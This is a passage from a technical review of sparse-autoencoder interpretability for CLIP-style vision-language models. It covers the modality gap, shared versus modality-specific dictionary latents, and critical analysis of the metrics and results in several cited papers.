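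This comparison couldn't reveal a new feature, since the dictionary came from CLIP before adaptation. It also covered only the image encoder. MaPLe changes the text vectors for the class names too, which PatchSAE can't detect, and that change may be part of why the flower classifier improved.

Using PatchSAE, Lim and colleagues also found latents that responded both to pictures of something and to its written name. One latent, for instance, was active on Christmas scenes and on photographs containing the word "Christmas". They call these latents multimodal, but CLIP's image encoder receives the printed word as pixels, like the rest of the photograph. The latents show that the image encoder connects a thing with the appearance of its written name. Determining whether the text encoder also has a Christmas feature, and whether it matches the one in the image encoder, requires activations from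 both encoders.

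## Using one dictionary for images and text

Well-known earlier work had found neurons in CLIP itself that resemble PatchSAE's Christmas latent. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied the image encoder of a mid-sized CLIP model, a convolutional network. Neuron 244 in its penultimate layer responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". By contrast, a person detector in InceptionV1 responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawings or text. The researchers called the CLIP neurons multimodal, after neurons in the human brain that respond to photographs of a particular person, such as Halle Berry, to drawings of her and to her written name.

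The researchers examined a neuron for Donald Trump more systematically by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, while images that activated it less strongly included pictures of associates such as Mike Pence. In a sample of 50 neurons from the final convolutional layer, the researchers judged 76% interpretable and 18% polysemantic. Many concepts had no neuron. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same work, mentions that CLIP often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no neuron for the city. They suspected that CLIP represents it as a direction or in some more complex form.

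All of these inputs were images, including the written names. The image encoder had learned to recognize written words, and these could even override the rest of the picture. When the researchers placed the word "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. But *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* analyzes only the image side, so these neurons aren't evidence of features shared with the text encoder. The researchers found CLIP's alignment with the text side less interesting because they expected it from the training objective.

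That objective aligns whole embeddings, though, and doesn't require the features inside them to match. The image encoder could represent Spider-Man with one direction, and the text encoder could reach nearly the same point by adding a direction for "spider" to one for "superhero". The modality gap makes it harder to tell whether the two encoders share features.

### The modality gap and its causes

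Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the separation between CLIP's image and text embeddings as the difference between the centres of the two groups:

$$\Delta = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i$$

where $u_i$ is an image embedding and $v_i$ is the embedding of its caption, both of length one. For 5,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset, the length of $\Delta$ was 0.82. The largest possible value is 2, for two groups at opposite points of the sphere.

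A simple case shows how CLIP can match images with captions despite this gap. Suppose that every image embedding has a last entry of 0.41 and every text embedding a last entry of −0.41. The other entries, $a_i$, describe the content. They are the same for an image and its caption, and they average to zero over the dataset. The centres are then 0.82 apart, and the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$ is

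$$u_i\cdot v_j = a_i\cdot a_j-0.17$$

An image and its caption have a cosine similarity of only 0.66. But the gap lowers every similarity by 0.17, whether the caption is right or wrong, so it doesn't change which caption scores highest.

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the cone effect, the tendency of a deep network to map all its inputs into a narrow range of directions. The average cosine between two inputs was 0.47 in the final layer of CLIP's vision transformer and 0.51 in its text transformer, whereas evenly spread directions would average about zero. The average was 0.99 in an image network with random weights, so training isn't the cause. Activation functions such as ReLU seem to matter most. The vectors $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ point in opposite directions, but ReLU turns them into $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which are at right angles. Many such layers push the vectors closer together.

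The cone's position depends on the random starting weights. When Liang and colleagues initialised a network 25 times and ran the same data through each copy, every copy produced a different cone. Two encoders will therefore usually start with different cones, even if both receive the same kind of data.

Training could still close the gap, so "Mind the Gap" tested whether closing it lowers the contrastive loss. The experiment moved the image and text embeddings of a trained CLIP model toward each other, rescaled them to length one and measured the loss again. With CLIP's multiplier of 100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. With much smaller multipliers, closing the gap reduced the loss. In a simulation with six image-text pairs, closing the gap raised the loss only when some images were closer to the wrong caption than to their own.

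The simple case above suggests why such mismatches matter. Suppose that without a gap, an image's cosine with a wrong caption is 0.1 higher than with its own. With a multiplier of 100, the loss for that image is about 10. The gap takes up 17% of each embedding's squared length, which shrinks all differences between cosines by 17%, so the loss falls to about 8.3. The loss stays near zero for images that match their own captions by a wide margin. A gap can therefore reduce the loss from confident mistakes when the multiplier is fixed.

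Liang and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch to separate the two causes. With ordinary random weights, the gap was 1.19 before training and 1.30 afterwards. In another set of runs, they first rotated the text embeddings to lie close to the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04. Training then widened it to 0.75, so both the starting weights and the loss contributed to the gap.

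Other researchers weigh these causes differently. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training even in an idealised set-up without the previously proposed factors. It attributes the gap to contrastive training itself and proposes the name "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training and an imbalance of information in the data, and notes that most of this work tested its hypotheses on a small number of data pairs. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) confirms that the gap remains common in CLIP-type models.

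Closing the modality gap in a trained model may not improve it. Liang and colleagues raised accuracy slightly by shifting the embeddings, for example from 54.1% to 56.5% on satellite images, but some datasets needed a smaller gap and others a larger one. According to *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, two attempts to narrow the gap after training showed that doing so may reduce performance. For interpretability, it seems better to leave the model unchanged and account for the gap when preparing activations for the dictionary.

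### Preparing activations from two encoders

A single SAE for both of CLIP's encoders has to use their joint embedding space. Each image has only one vector there, so the latents can't show where in the image a concept appears. They may also miss details that an earlier layer represented but that CLIP didn't need for matching images with captions.

Researchers could use earlier layers by sharing only the list of latents, as Thasarathan and colleagues did. But their three image encoders could all process the same photograph. With an image encoder and a text encoder, one processes the photograph and the other processes its caption. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" omits the dog's breed, the weather and nearly everything else in the picture, so a code computed from it can't reconstruct those details.

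An SAE normally has only one bias for both modalities, so the next choice is how to centre the vectors. In the simple case above, the best bias is halfway between the two groups, which leaves 0.41 in the last entry of every image vector and −0.41 in the last entry of every text vector. The dictionary must then use latents to represent modality, or build the offset into the directions of its concept latents. The second option encourages a modality split, in which one concept activates different latents for images and for text.

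Subtracting each modality's own average from its vectors removes the offset, and researchers can add the averages back after decoding. But the averages also contain content. If most of the pictures show dogs and most of the texts describe cars, subtracting the averages removes part of "dog" from the pictures and part of "car" from the texts. Using pictures with their own captions reduces this problem because both sets then cover roughly the same things. Even after the subtraction, the two modalities may still differ in how their vectors spread around their averages.

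The relative scale of image and text vectors matters because the SAE minimises squared error. If the text vectors were twice as long as the image vectors, the same relative error would add four times as much to the loss on text, and training would favour text. CLIP's normalised embeddings all have length one, but centring can make them unequal. The average squared length left after centring is one minus the squared length of the average vector, and that squared length is almost exactly the average cosine between two inputs. Liang and colleagues' average cosines of 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text would leave about 0.53 and 0.49. These are nearly equal, so rescaling would change little, though it could matter for another model.

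The SAE loss sums the reconstruction errors of individual vectors, so shuffling the captions among the images would not change it. Pairing therefore affects the dictionary only if the objective also includes a term that compares an image's code with its caption's. Paired data still help researchers match the content of the image and text sets and compare the codes after training.

Researchers can also train a separate dictionary for each modality and match latents afterward. Each dictionary can then fit its own modality, but missing matches are hard to interpret because the learned latents also depend on the random seed. An image latent may have no counterpart in the text dictionary because the modalities differ or because the training runs do. Comparing two image dictionaries trained with different seeds would show how many matches to expect when the modality is the same. A shared dictionary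 avoids the matching step because each latent has the same direction for both modalities, but the SAE loss doesn't require both modalities to use it.

### A vocabulary of words or a learned dictionary

It is also possible to skip training and use words as the dictionary. SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, describes an image embedding as a sparse combination of CLIP's text embeddings for a chosen vocabulary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) gives its objective as

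$$\hat c = \arg\min_c\ \lVert u-Dc\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert c\rVert_1$$

Here $u$ is the image embedding, the columns of $D$ are the text embeddings of the vocabulary, and $c$ contains one coefficient for each word. The objective resembles the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty, but $D$ is fixed and SpLiCE has no trained encoder, so it solves the optimisation problem separately for each image.

The modality gap affects SpLiCE directly, because SpLiCE builds image embeddings from text embeddings. In the simple case, suppose a picture of a dog and the word "dog" have embeddings with identical content but last entries of 0.41 and −0.41. Without a sparsity penalty, the best coefficient is their cosine, 0.66, and the reconstruction still misses 56% of the image embedding's squared length, even though the word is exactly right. If we first subtract each modality's average, the same word reconstructs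 the picture perfectly.

Every SpLiCE coefficient has a name from the start, so nobody has to inspect photographs to guess what a latent means. But the vocabulary limits the explanation. If it contains "dog" but not "corgi", SpLiCE might describe a picture of a corgi as a combination of "dog", "short" and "orange". It might describe a visual pattern with no common name as a list of loosely related words.

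Learned dictionaries, such as DN-CBM's or the one Zaigrajew and colleagues trained on CLIP in 2025, can contain concepts missing from a predefined list, but researchers have to interpret and name the latents afterwards. They are also better suited than SpLiCE to testing whether images and text share features, because SpLiCE assumes that text directions can describe images.

### One sparse autoencoder for both encoders

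Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, trained a dictionary of this kind on both of CLIP's encoders. The project began with a 2024 paper, *The Multi-faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, which they revised in 2025 under the same title. Some differences between the versions affect the results.

Their multimodal SAE uses one encoder matrix, one decoder matrix and one bias for images and text. For each image-text pair, the loss is the sum of the two reconstruction errors:

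$$L = \lVert u-\hat u\rVert^2+\lVert v-\hat v\rVert^2$$

The researchers trained it on about 2.9 million image-caption pairs from the web, taken from the Conceptual Captions dataset. They used 1,024 latents, equal to the embedding dimension, and a TopK activation function with $k=32$. They found that these settings best balanced sparsity and performance on other tasks. The dictionary is small compared with PatchSAE's, which has 49,152 latents, so many specific concepts probably share latents or have none.

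It is not entirely clear which CLIP model they used, because the appendix names both ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50. It gives the number of dimensions as 1,024, which fits the ResNet-50 version, while the joint space of ViT-B/32 has 512.

Yan and colleagues also adapted non-negative contrastive learning, the method Wang and colleagues had used to train image encoders with sparse features. They kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained a small network $g$ on top of both, using the loss

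$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp\big(g(u)\cdot g(v)\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{v^-}\exp\big(g(u)\cdot g(v^-)\big)}\right],\qquad g\ge 0$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the image's own caption and $v^-$ is the embedding of another caption. Unlike the SAE loss, this loss depends on which caption is paired with which image. Suppose a photograph has a value of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.5 for "grainy", and its caption has 0.7 for "dog" and 0 for "grainy". The dot product is $0.8\times0.7+0.5\times0=0.56$, so "grainy" contributes nothing. A feature that is active only on images can't help match them with captions, so this loss doesn't reward the network for keeping it. The SAE loss may still reward keeping "grainy", because it can help reconstruct the image embedding.

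Multimodal non-negative contrastive learning should therefore favour features that both modalities use. The researchers observed that its features were much less sparse than the SAE's. The formula requires non-negative outputs, and the network in the 2025 version ends with a ReLU, but the network in the 2026 appendix code ends with a linear layer, which can produce negative values. Unless a further step removes these values, the argument for non-negative features doesn't apply.

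### The Modality Dominance Score

Training one dictionary on both modalities doesn't reveal which latents respond to images, to text or to both. To find out, Yan and colleagues defined the Modality Dominance Score. They encoded about 15,000 image-text pairs that they had not used for training, and computed for each feature $j$

$$R_j = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z^{\text{img}}_{ij}|}{|z^{\text{img}}_{ij}|+|z^{\text{txt}}_{ij}|}$$

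where $M$ is the number of pairs, $z^{\text{img}}_{ij}$ is the feature's value on image $i$ and $z^{\text{txt}}_{ij}$ is its value on the caption. If a feature has a value of 0.6 on an image and 0.2 on the caption, the ratio for that pair is $0.6/0.8=0.75$. A score of 1 means that the feature is active only on images, and a score of 0 that it is active only on text.

The ratio is undefined when the feature is inactive on both the image and its caption, because the formula then divides zero by zero. This is usual in a sparse code. With $k=32$, at most 64 of the 1,024 latents can be active on the image or its caption, so at least 960 ratios per pair, or 94%, are undefined. The researchers say in the appendix that they removed latents that were never active, but they don't explain how they handled the undefined ratios.

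How the average treats undefined pairs can determine the result. Suppose a latent is active on 100 of 15,000 pairs, and its ratio is 0.75 on each of those 100. If the average skips the undefined pairs, the latent scores 0.75 and appears to favour images. If the average counts them as zero, the latent scores 0.005 and appears to respond almost only to text. If it counts them as one half, the latent scores 0.502 and appears evenly balanced.

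A score near 0.5 doesn't prove that the two modalities share a feature, either. A latent that is active on only the image in half of its pairs and only the caption in the other half has a score of exactly 0.5, even though it is never active on both. Counting the pairs in which both the image and the caption activate the latent would reveal this.

Yan and colleagues also applied the score to CLIP's own embedding coordinates, which can be negative. This creates a further problem because the formula takes absolute values and so ignores sign. If a coordinate is always 0.3 for images and −0.3 for text, its ratio is 0.5 for every pair and it counts as balanced, even though its sign separates all images from all text. A coordinate that carries the modality gap could therefore look like a shared feature.

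The researchers then divided the features into three groups using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the scores. Features above $\mu+\sigma$ are image-dominant, those below $\mu-\sigma$ are text-dominant, and the rest are cross-modal. A feature's label therefore depends on the other features' scores. If the mean were 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.05, a feature that scored 0.74 would count as text-dominant, even though it responds more strongly to images than to text.

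The examples in the paper partly fit the labels. The images that most activated feature 647, an image-dominant feature, contained repeated patterns. Two of its top captions mentioned something similar, such as tufted upholstery, but others had no obvious connection. Another image-dominant feature, 667, responded to blue, watery scenes in images and to winter in some of its texts, but also to a caption about a red leather belt. For feature 34, a text-dominant feature, the captions described affectionate couples and most of the images contained red. The clearest match was feature 47, a cross-modal feature that responded to outdoor scenery in both modalities. Each of the other three could represent one concept that the two modalities express differently, or several concepts on one coordinate. Eight photographs and a few captions aren't enough to decide, so the researchers also measured how similar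 a feature's top examples are.

### Deleting image and text features

Yan and colleagues tested the score by deleting each group of features and training a classifier on what remained. If image-dominant features carry mainly information about images, deleting them should reduce accuracy on images more than deleting the same number of random features. The table gives the accuracies for classifying images and captions from COCO:

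| Deleted features | Number | Image accuracy | Image accuracy, random deletion | Text accuracy | Text accuracy, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77.6% | – | 71.3% | – |
| Image-dominant | 426 | 75.0% | 75.7% | 70.2% | 69.4% |
| Text-dominant | 554 | 76.0% | 75.6% | 68.3% | 69.3% |
| Cross-modal | 44 | 76.9% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 71.0% |

Deleting the image-dominant features reduced image accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The paper reports a drop of 2.1 points for random deletion, although the printed accuracies differ by only 1.9. Deleting the text-dominant features reduced text accuracy by 3.0 points, compared with 2.0 for random deletion. Deleting either group reduced accuracy in the other modality by less than random deletion did, so all four comparisons went in the expected direction.

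The differences are small, however. Most of the 2.6-point drop that might be attributed to removing image information also occurs when the deleted features are random. The appendix mentions five runs per experiment and relative standard deviations below 3% for accuracy, but in a passage about a different experiment. If no tighter bound applies here, the standard deviation could be as high as about 2 points, which is larger than any of the differences from random deletion. The classifier also lost only about 2 points when more than half of the features were missing, so the embedding seems to contain the same information in many places. This makes deletion a weak test, because the remaining features can make up for the ones removed.

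The test also doesn't evaluate the shared dictionary, because the deleted features were coordinates of the embedding from a larger CLIP model, ViT-H/14, not SAE latents. The results suggest that the score captures some difference between coordinates, but they don't show that the SAE separated image features from text features. Yan and colleagues did use the SAE latents in one of their applications, a study of gender classification.

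The sizes of the groups are a more serious problem, because the rule of one standard deviation can't produce them. The three groups add up to 1,024, and the 554 text-dominant features make up 54% of the total. But at most half of any set of values can lie one standard deviation or more below the mean. Suppose that a share $p$ of the values does. These values contribute at least $p\sigma^2$ to the variance. The rest must lie above the mean by at least $p\sigma/(1-p)$ on average to balance them, which adds at least $p^2\sigma^2/(1-p)$. The total is at least

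$$p\sigma^2+\frac{p^2\sigma^2}{1-p}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\sigma^2$$

The variance is $\sigma^2$ by definition, so $p$ can't be greater than one half. With $p=0.54$, the variance would have to be at least 1.18 times itself.

The researchers must have used a different cut-off for this test or made an error in the counts. The appendix doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it gives group shares for CLIP, the SAE, the network trained with the non-negative loss, and DeCLIP, a variant of CLIP also trained to match images with images and texts with texts. In these four, the text-dominant share is at most 20%, and the cross-modal share ranges from 34 to 82%. In the deletion test, the cross-modal share is 4%, although the paper describes cross-modal features as the majority. ViT-H/14 may differ from the other models, but no difference between models could make 54% possible under the stated rule.

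The versions also differ on which modality CLIP's features favour. In the 2025 version, Yan and colleagues wrote that most CLIP features are text-dominant, with scores below 50%, and that a long tail of features favours images. In the 2026 version, they wrote that the distribution skews towards images. Both statements could describe the same histogram, since statisticians call a distribution skewed towards the side with the long tail, even if most values lie on the other side. But a reader would draw opposite conclusions about the typical feature from the two statements.

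The formula also changed, which could have changed the scores. The 2025 version had no absolute values, so a coordinate with a value of 0.6 on an image and −0.2 on the caption has a ratio of $0.6/0.4=1.5$, which is outside the intended range. The later formula gives 0.75. The group sizes can't resolve the disagreement, because the rule defines each group relative to the mean. The mean score would show whether the features lean toward images or text on average, provided that the researchers also explained how they handled pairs with no activity.

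## Why one concept gets separate image and text features

A dictionary trained on images and text could represent "dog" with one latent that is active on both photographs of dogs and sentences about them. It could also use a separate latent for each modality, which is called a modality split. A split makes sparse codes hard to use across modalities. If a photograph of a dog activates latent 12 and its caption activates latent 840, their codes have nothing in common, and a researcher who finds the "dog" latent on captions can't use it to edit a photograph.

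Ordinary SAEs learn separate image and text features for many concepts, but researchers disagree about why. The SAE may fail to find features that the model shares between modalities, or the model itself may use different directions for the same concept in images and in text.

### Dictionaries of mostly unimodal latents

In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied the models CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, and AIMv2, the last of which is autoregressive. They ran the COCO dataset through each model and saved 600,000 embeddings, scaled to length one. After comparing five ways of learning a dictionary, they chose BatchTopK SAEs, which balanced sparsity and reconstruction slightly better than the others.

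They gave each latent $i$ a modality score:

$$m_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}[z_i]}$$

A score of 1 means the latent is active only on images, and 0 means only on text, as in Yan and colleagues' Modality Dominance Score. But this score divides one average by another, so a pair on which the latent is inactive adds zero to both, whereas a ratio calculated for that pair alone would be undefined. A latent with a value of 0.6 on 100 images and 0.2 on their captions, and inactive on 14,900 other pairs, scores 0.75.

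In all four models, almost all latents were unimodal. Papadimitriou and colleagues checked whether this was an accident of training. Five SAEs trained on the same SigLIP2 embeddings with different random seeds had an average stability of only 0.16, where 1 means identical dictionaries. But 512 of the 4,096 latents accounted for about 99% of the total activation, and these 512 had a stability of 0.92. The researchers also varied the proportion of images and text in the training data. The modality with more data received more latents, but the most active latents changed little.

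A latent can be unimodal without representing modality. According to the paper's introduction, many latents are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to the directions that separate images from text. For example, as in the earlier simple case, let every image embedding have a last entry of 0.41 and every text embedding −0.41. Suppose the direction of a "dog" latent has a component of 0.95 along the dog content and 0.30 along the last entry, which puts it about 73 degrees from the modality axis. If a photograph and its caption both contain "dog" at strength 0.2, the latent's reading is $0.19+0.12=0.31$ on the photograph and $0.19-0.12=0.07$ on the caption. With a cut-off of 0.2, the latent is active only on the photograph, even though its direction lies mostly along the dog content.

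### The bridge score

If images and text activate different latents, something else must explain why CLIP gives a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. Papadimitriou and colleagues proposed the bridge score, which measures how much a pair of latents contributes to that similarity. For latent $i$ on images and latent $j$ on the matching texts, it is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z^{\text{img}}_i\,z^{\text{txt}}_j\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j)$$

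The first factor is large when the two latents tend to be active on the same image-text pairs, and the second when their directions are similar. A high bridge score requires both. An image latent for "dog" and a text latent for "leash" may often be active together, but their bridge score is zero if their directions are at right angles.

The formula follows from the decoder, which reconstructs each input as a weighted sum of directions. The dot product of a reconstructed image and a reconstructed caption is therefore the sum of $z^{\text{img}}_i z^{\text{txt}}_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)$ over all $i$ and $j$. Averaged over image-caption pairs, this equals the sum of all the bridge scores, so each score is one feature pair's contribution to the average similarity between images and their captions.

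For example, suppose a "dog" latent for images and another for text both have a value of 0.5 on the same 2% of pairs, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5. Their bridge score is $0.02\times0.25\times0.5=0.0025$. A single shared latent with the same values would score 0.005. The split here halves the concept's contribution to the similarity but doesn't remove it, so a dictionary of unimodal latents can still describe a model that matches images with text.

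### The case that ordinary SAEs miss shared features

Dhimoïla and colleagues blame the SAE. Since many dictionaries can explain the same embeddings, they added an assumption to choose between them. The Iso-Energy assumption is that a concept shared by both modalities has the same energy, or average squared activation, in each:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{img}}\big[z_k^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{txt}}\big[z_k^2\big]$$

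Equal energy doesn't guarantee that a latent represents one concept. A latent that is active on 2% of photographs, all of dogs, and equally strongly on 2% of captions, all about cars, would also satisfy the equation. The training method is stricter because it compares each image with its own caption. It adds an alignment penalty to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}}-\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(z^{\text{img}}_i,\,z^{\text{txt}}_i\big)$$

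Here $z^{\text{img}}_i$ and $z^{\text{txt}}_i$ are the full codes of the $i$-th image and its caption, $N$ is the number of pairs in the batch and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The cosine is 0 if the codes share no active latents and 1 if they are identical. With $\beta$ at about 0.0001, the penalty only slightly encourages shared latents.

Such a penalty might create shared latents for concepts that the model represents separately in each modality, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested it on artificial embeddings with a known dictionary. They paired the learned latents with the true ones as well as possible, then measured how accurately their activation patterns matched. When the two modalities used clearly different directions for a concept, the accuracy was 0.83 without the penalty and 0.81 with it, so the penalty did little harm. When the directions were nearly identical, with a cosine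 of 0.999, the accuracy rose from 0.29 without the penalty to 0.52 with it. The SAE without the penalty had learned unimodal latents that didn't exist in the true dictionary.

This shows that a modality split can come from the SAE alone. The penalty only partly solved the problem, because an accuracy of 0.52 is still far below the 0.8 that both methods reached in the other setting. The test also covered only two degrees of similarity between directions, so it doesn't show at what similarity the penalty starts to help.

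For real models, the researchers trained matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, on a million image-text pairs from LAION, a web dataset. The models were two sizes of CLIP, two of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), SigLIP and SigLIP2. The researchers counted a latent as bimodal if between 5 and 95% of its energy came from images. For most latents, the fraction from images was close to 0, 0.5 or 1, so the exact limits mattered little.

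Functional alignment is the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal latent, divided by the total for pairs of unimodal latents. For the smaller CLIP model, it rose from 0.33 to 4.23 with the penalty, so the share of image-text similarity involving a bimodal latent rose from about 25% to 81%. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, from 86% to 84%.

The paper reports a more than tenfold increase in functional alignment across models, but its table shows an increase that large only for the smaller CLIP. The other five ratios rose by factors of about 1.6 to 3.9. For SigLIP2 the ratio reached only 1.48, so pairs of unimodal latents still accounted for about 40% of the similarity. The abstract's claim that bimodal latents carry all of the alignment is therefore too strong.

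### Removing the unimodal latents

If unimodal latents contain only modality-specific information, a researcher should be able to delete them without preventing the model from matching images with captions. The algebra is simple. Split an image embedding into a shared part $\gamma_I$ and an image-specific part $\omega_I$, and a text embedding into $\gamma_T$ and $\omega_T$. If the modality-specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared parts, then

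$$(\gamma_I+\omega_I)\cdot(\gamma_T+\omega_T)=\gamma_I\cdot\gamma_T$$

and removing $\omega_I$ and $\omega_T$ changes no dot product between an image and a text.

When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed the unimodal latents from CLIP's codes and decoded the rest, the distance between the average image and the average text fell from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's average also closes that distance, but a classifier that used each embedding's distance to nearby images could still tell the two groups apart with 99% accuracy. When the unimodal latents were removed, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

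The removal reduced performance somewhat. The table gives results for the smaller CLIP model. Recall@1 is the share of images and captions for which the correct partner ranks first, here out of 256 candidates. Zero-shot accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly by comparing them with descriptions of the classes.

| Test | Original CLIP embeddings | Reconstructed by the SAE | Reconstructed without unimodal latents |
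|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, Recall@1 | 97% | 88.2% | 76.0% |
| COCO, Recall@1 | 71% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| ImageNet, zero-shot accuracy | 60% | 35.0% | 34.0% |

The abstract's claim that removing unimodal latents doesn't harm performance is roughly true of zero-shot accuracy, and of LAION retrieval with the larger models. The larger OpenCLIP model scored 96.4% on LAION both before and after the removal. For the smaller CLIP, recall fell by 10 to 12 points, so some of the latents classed as unimodal must have helped match images with captions. The baseline for the comparison was the SAE's reconstruction, which had already lost 25 points of zero-shot accuracy.

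Many of the removed latents had a clear meaning. Some image-only latents responded to badly cropped pictures or logos, and some text-only latents responded to news headlines or lists of famous names. The few text-only latents with very high energy were instead variations on a single offset that marks the input as text. They had nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, and almost every text activated exactly one of them. A single bias shared by both modalities can't absorb this offset.

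Dhimoïla and colleagues also used the bimodal latents to edit image embeddings. To get from a photograph of a ruby to one of a sapphire, one can add the embedding of "is not red but blue" to the photograph's embedding and look for the nearest image. But this also adds whatever marks the text embedding as text, so the result is unlike any real image embedding. They therefore added only the part of the text embedding that bimodal latents describe. On FashionIQ, a dataset of clothes with written descriptions of how items differ, this barely changed retrieval for CLIP (68.3% against 68.1%) and improved it slightly for SigLIP (81.2% against 79.4%). It had a bigger effect on how closely the edited embeddings resembled real ones. For SigLIP2, a classifier could distinguish ordinary edits from real image embeddings 99% of the time, but edits with bimodal latents only 61% of the time.

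### The case that the directions differ

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) offer the other explanation in *Same Concept, Different Directions*. They argue that ordinary SAEs and the alignment penalty both rely on an untested assumption that a concept has the same direction in image and text embeddings. They call a violation of this assumption cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

Researchers trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, with up to 8,192 latents each. They then computed the correlation between every image latent and every text latent over pairs of COCO images and captions. A high correlation suggests that two latents represent the same concept. Finally, they measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the latents' directions.

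An image latent and a text latent both responded to baseball, and their activations had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity between their directions was only 0.58. For a pair that responded to policemen, the similarity was 0.50. More strongly correlated latents tended to have more similar directions, but even above a correlation of 0.8 the cosine similarities didn't cluster near 1. The pattern was the same in CLIP, OpenCLIP, SigLIP2 and MetaCLIP, and in larger versions of all four.

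Lee and colleagues suggest that contrastive training may cause the difference. Each concept adds to the similarity of matching pairs in proportion to its average squared strength, so aligning a common concept increases that similarity more than aligning a rare one. Rare concepts may therefore remain less aligned.

They also prove that at least one concept must have different image and text directions whenever matching embeddings have an average cosine below 1. The proof assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts at the same strengths, which is rarely true. If a photograph shows a dog on grass and its caption mentions only the dog, the embeddings could be $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$, with a cosine of 0.71 even though "dog" has the same direction in both. The measurements on real models are therefore better evidence than the proof.

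If the directions do differ, the reconstruction loss favours a modality split. Take a concept with the image direction $\phi=(1,\ 0)$ and the text direction $\psi=(0.5,\ 0.87)$, which have a cosine of 0.5. With one latent for each direction and only the stronger one active, the SAE reconstructs both vectors perfectly. If a single latent has to serve both, its best direction lies halfway between them, at $w=(0.87,\ 0.5)$. The latent's value is then 0.87 for either modality, and the decoder returns

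$$0.87\,w=(0.75,\ 0.43)$$

The image error is $(0.25,\ -0.43)$, with a squared length of 0.25, and the text error is just as large. The merged latent therefore loses a quarter of the concept's energy in each modality. For a cosine of $\rho$, the loss is $(1-\rho)/2$, so merging the two baseball latents would lose 21%.

Using a smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem of separate image and text features. An SAE with too few latents has to merge some directions, but the loss from merging them depends on the angle between them, not their meanings. If "dog" and "wolf" in photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, merging them loses only 10% of the energy, so training favours a latent for photographs of dogs and wolves over one for dogs in both modalities.

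### Two descriptions of the same embeddings

The two explanations are closer than they look. The directions $\phi$ and $\psi$ can also be written in terms of the shared direction $w$ and a remainder $r=(0.5,\ -0.87)$:

$$\phi=0.87\,w+0.5\,r,\qquad \psi=0.87\,w-0.5\,r$$

A dictionary with latents for $w$, $r$ and $-r$ reconstructs both vectors perfectly, and its "dog" latent is active on both modalities. A dictionary with latents for $\phi$ and $\psi$ is just as accurate but has a separate "dog" latent for each modality, so reconstruction error can't be used to choose between them. Dhimoïla and colleagues built this ambiguity into their artificial data, where two dictionaries produce exactly the same embeddings.

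Whether shared or separate directions give the simpler description depends on the remainders. If all concepts have the same image remainder and the same text remainder, a hundred concepts need 102 latents with shared directions and 200 with separate ones. An image with 20 concepts would need only one extra active latent with shared directions. If each concept has its own remainders, the shared description needs 300 latents, and the image needs 40 active latents instead of 20. Separate directions are then simpler, so a sparse dictionary should have separate image and text latents for each concept.

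The evidence suggests that the difference between a concept's image and text features is partly common to all concepts and partly specific to each one. The nearly identical high-energy latents that Dhimoïla and colleagues found are the common part. Lee and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each modality, so each SAE's bias should have absorbed any offset common to all its inputs. The image and text directions they matched were still far apart, which suggests that part of the difference is specific to the concept.

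Because SAE latents vary with the training seed, that second conclusion needs to be checked against the distance between matched latents from two image SAEs trained with different seeds. Papadimitriou and colleagues' stability figures suggest that the result would depend on how common the latent is. Their most active latents had an average cosine of 0.92 between seeds, so a cosine of 0.58 would be hard to explain by seed variation for a common concept, but unremarkable for a rare one.

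The two baseball latents may also differ in content. Photographs of baseball nearly always show grass, uniforms and a crowd, while captions often mention only a player and a bat, so the image latent's direction probably includes some of these extra details. This would be a real difference between the features, but it wouldn't mean that CLIP encodes the idea of baseball in two ways.

### Ways to align image and text latents

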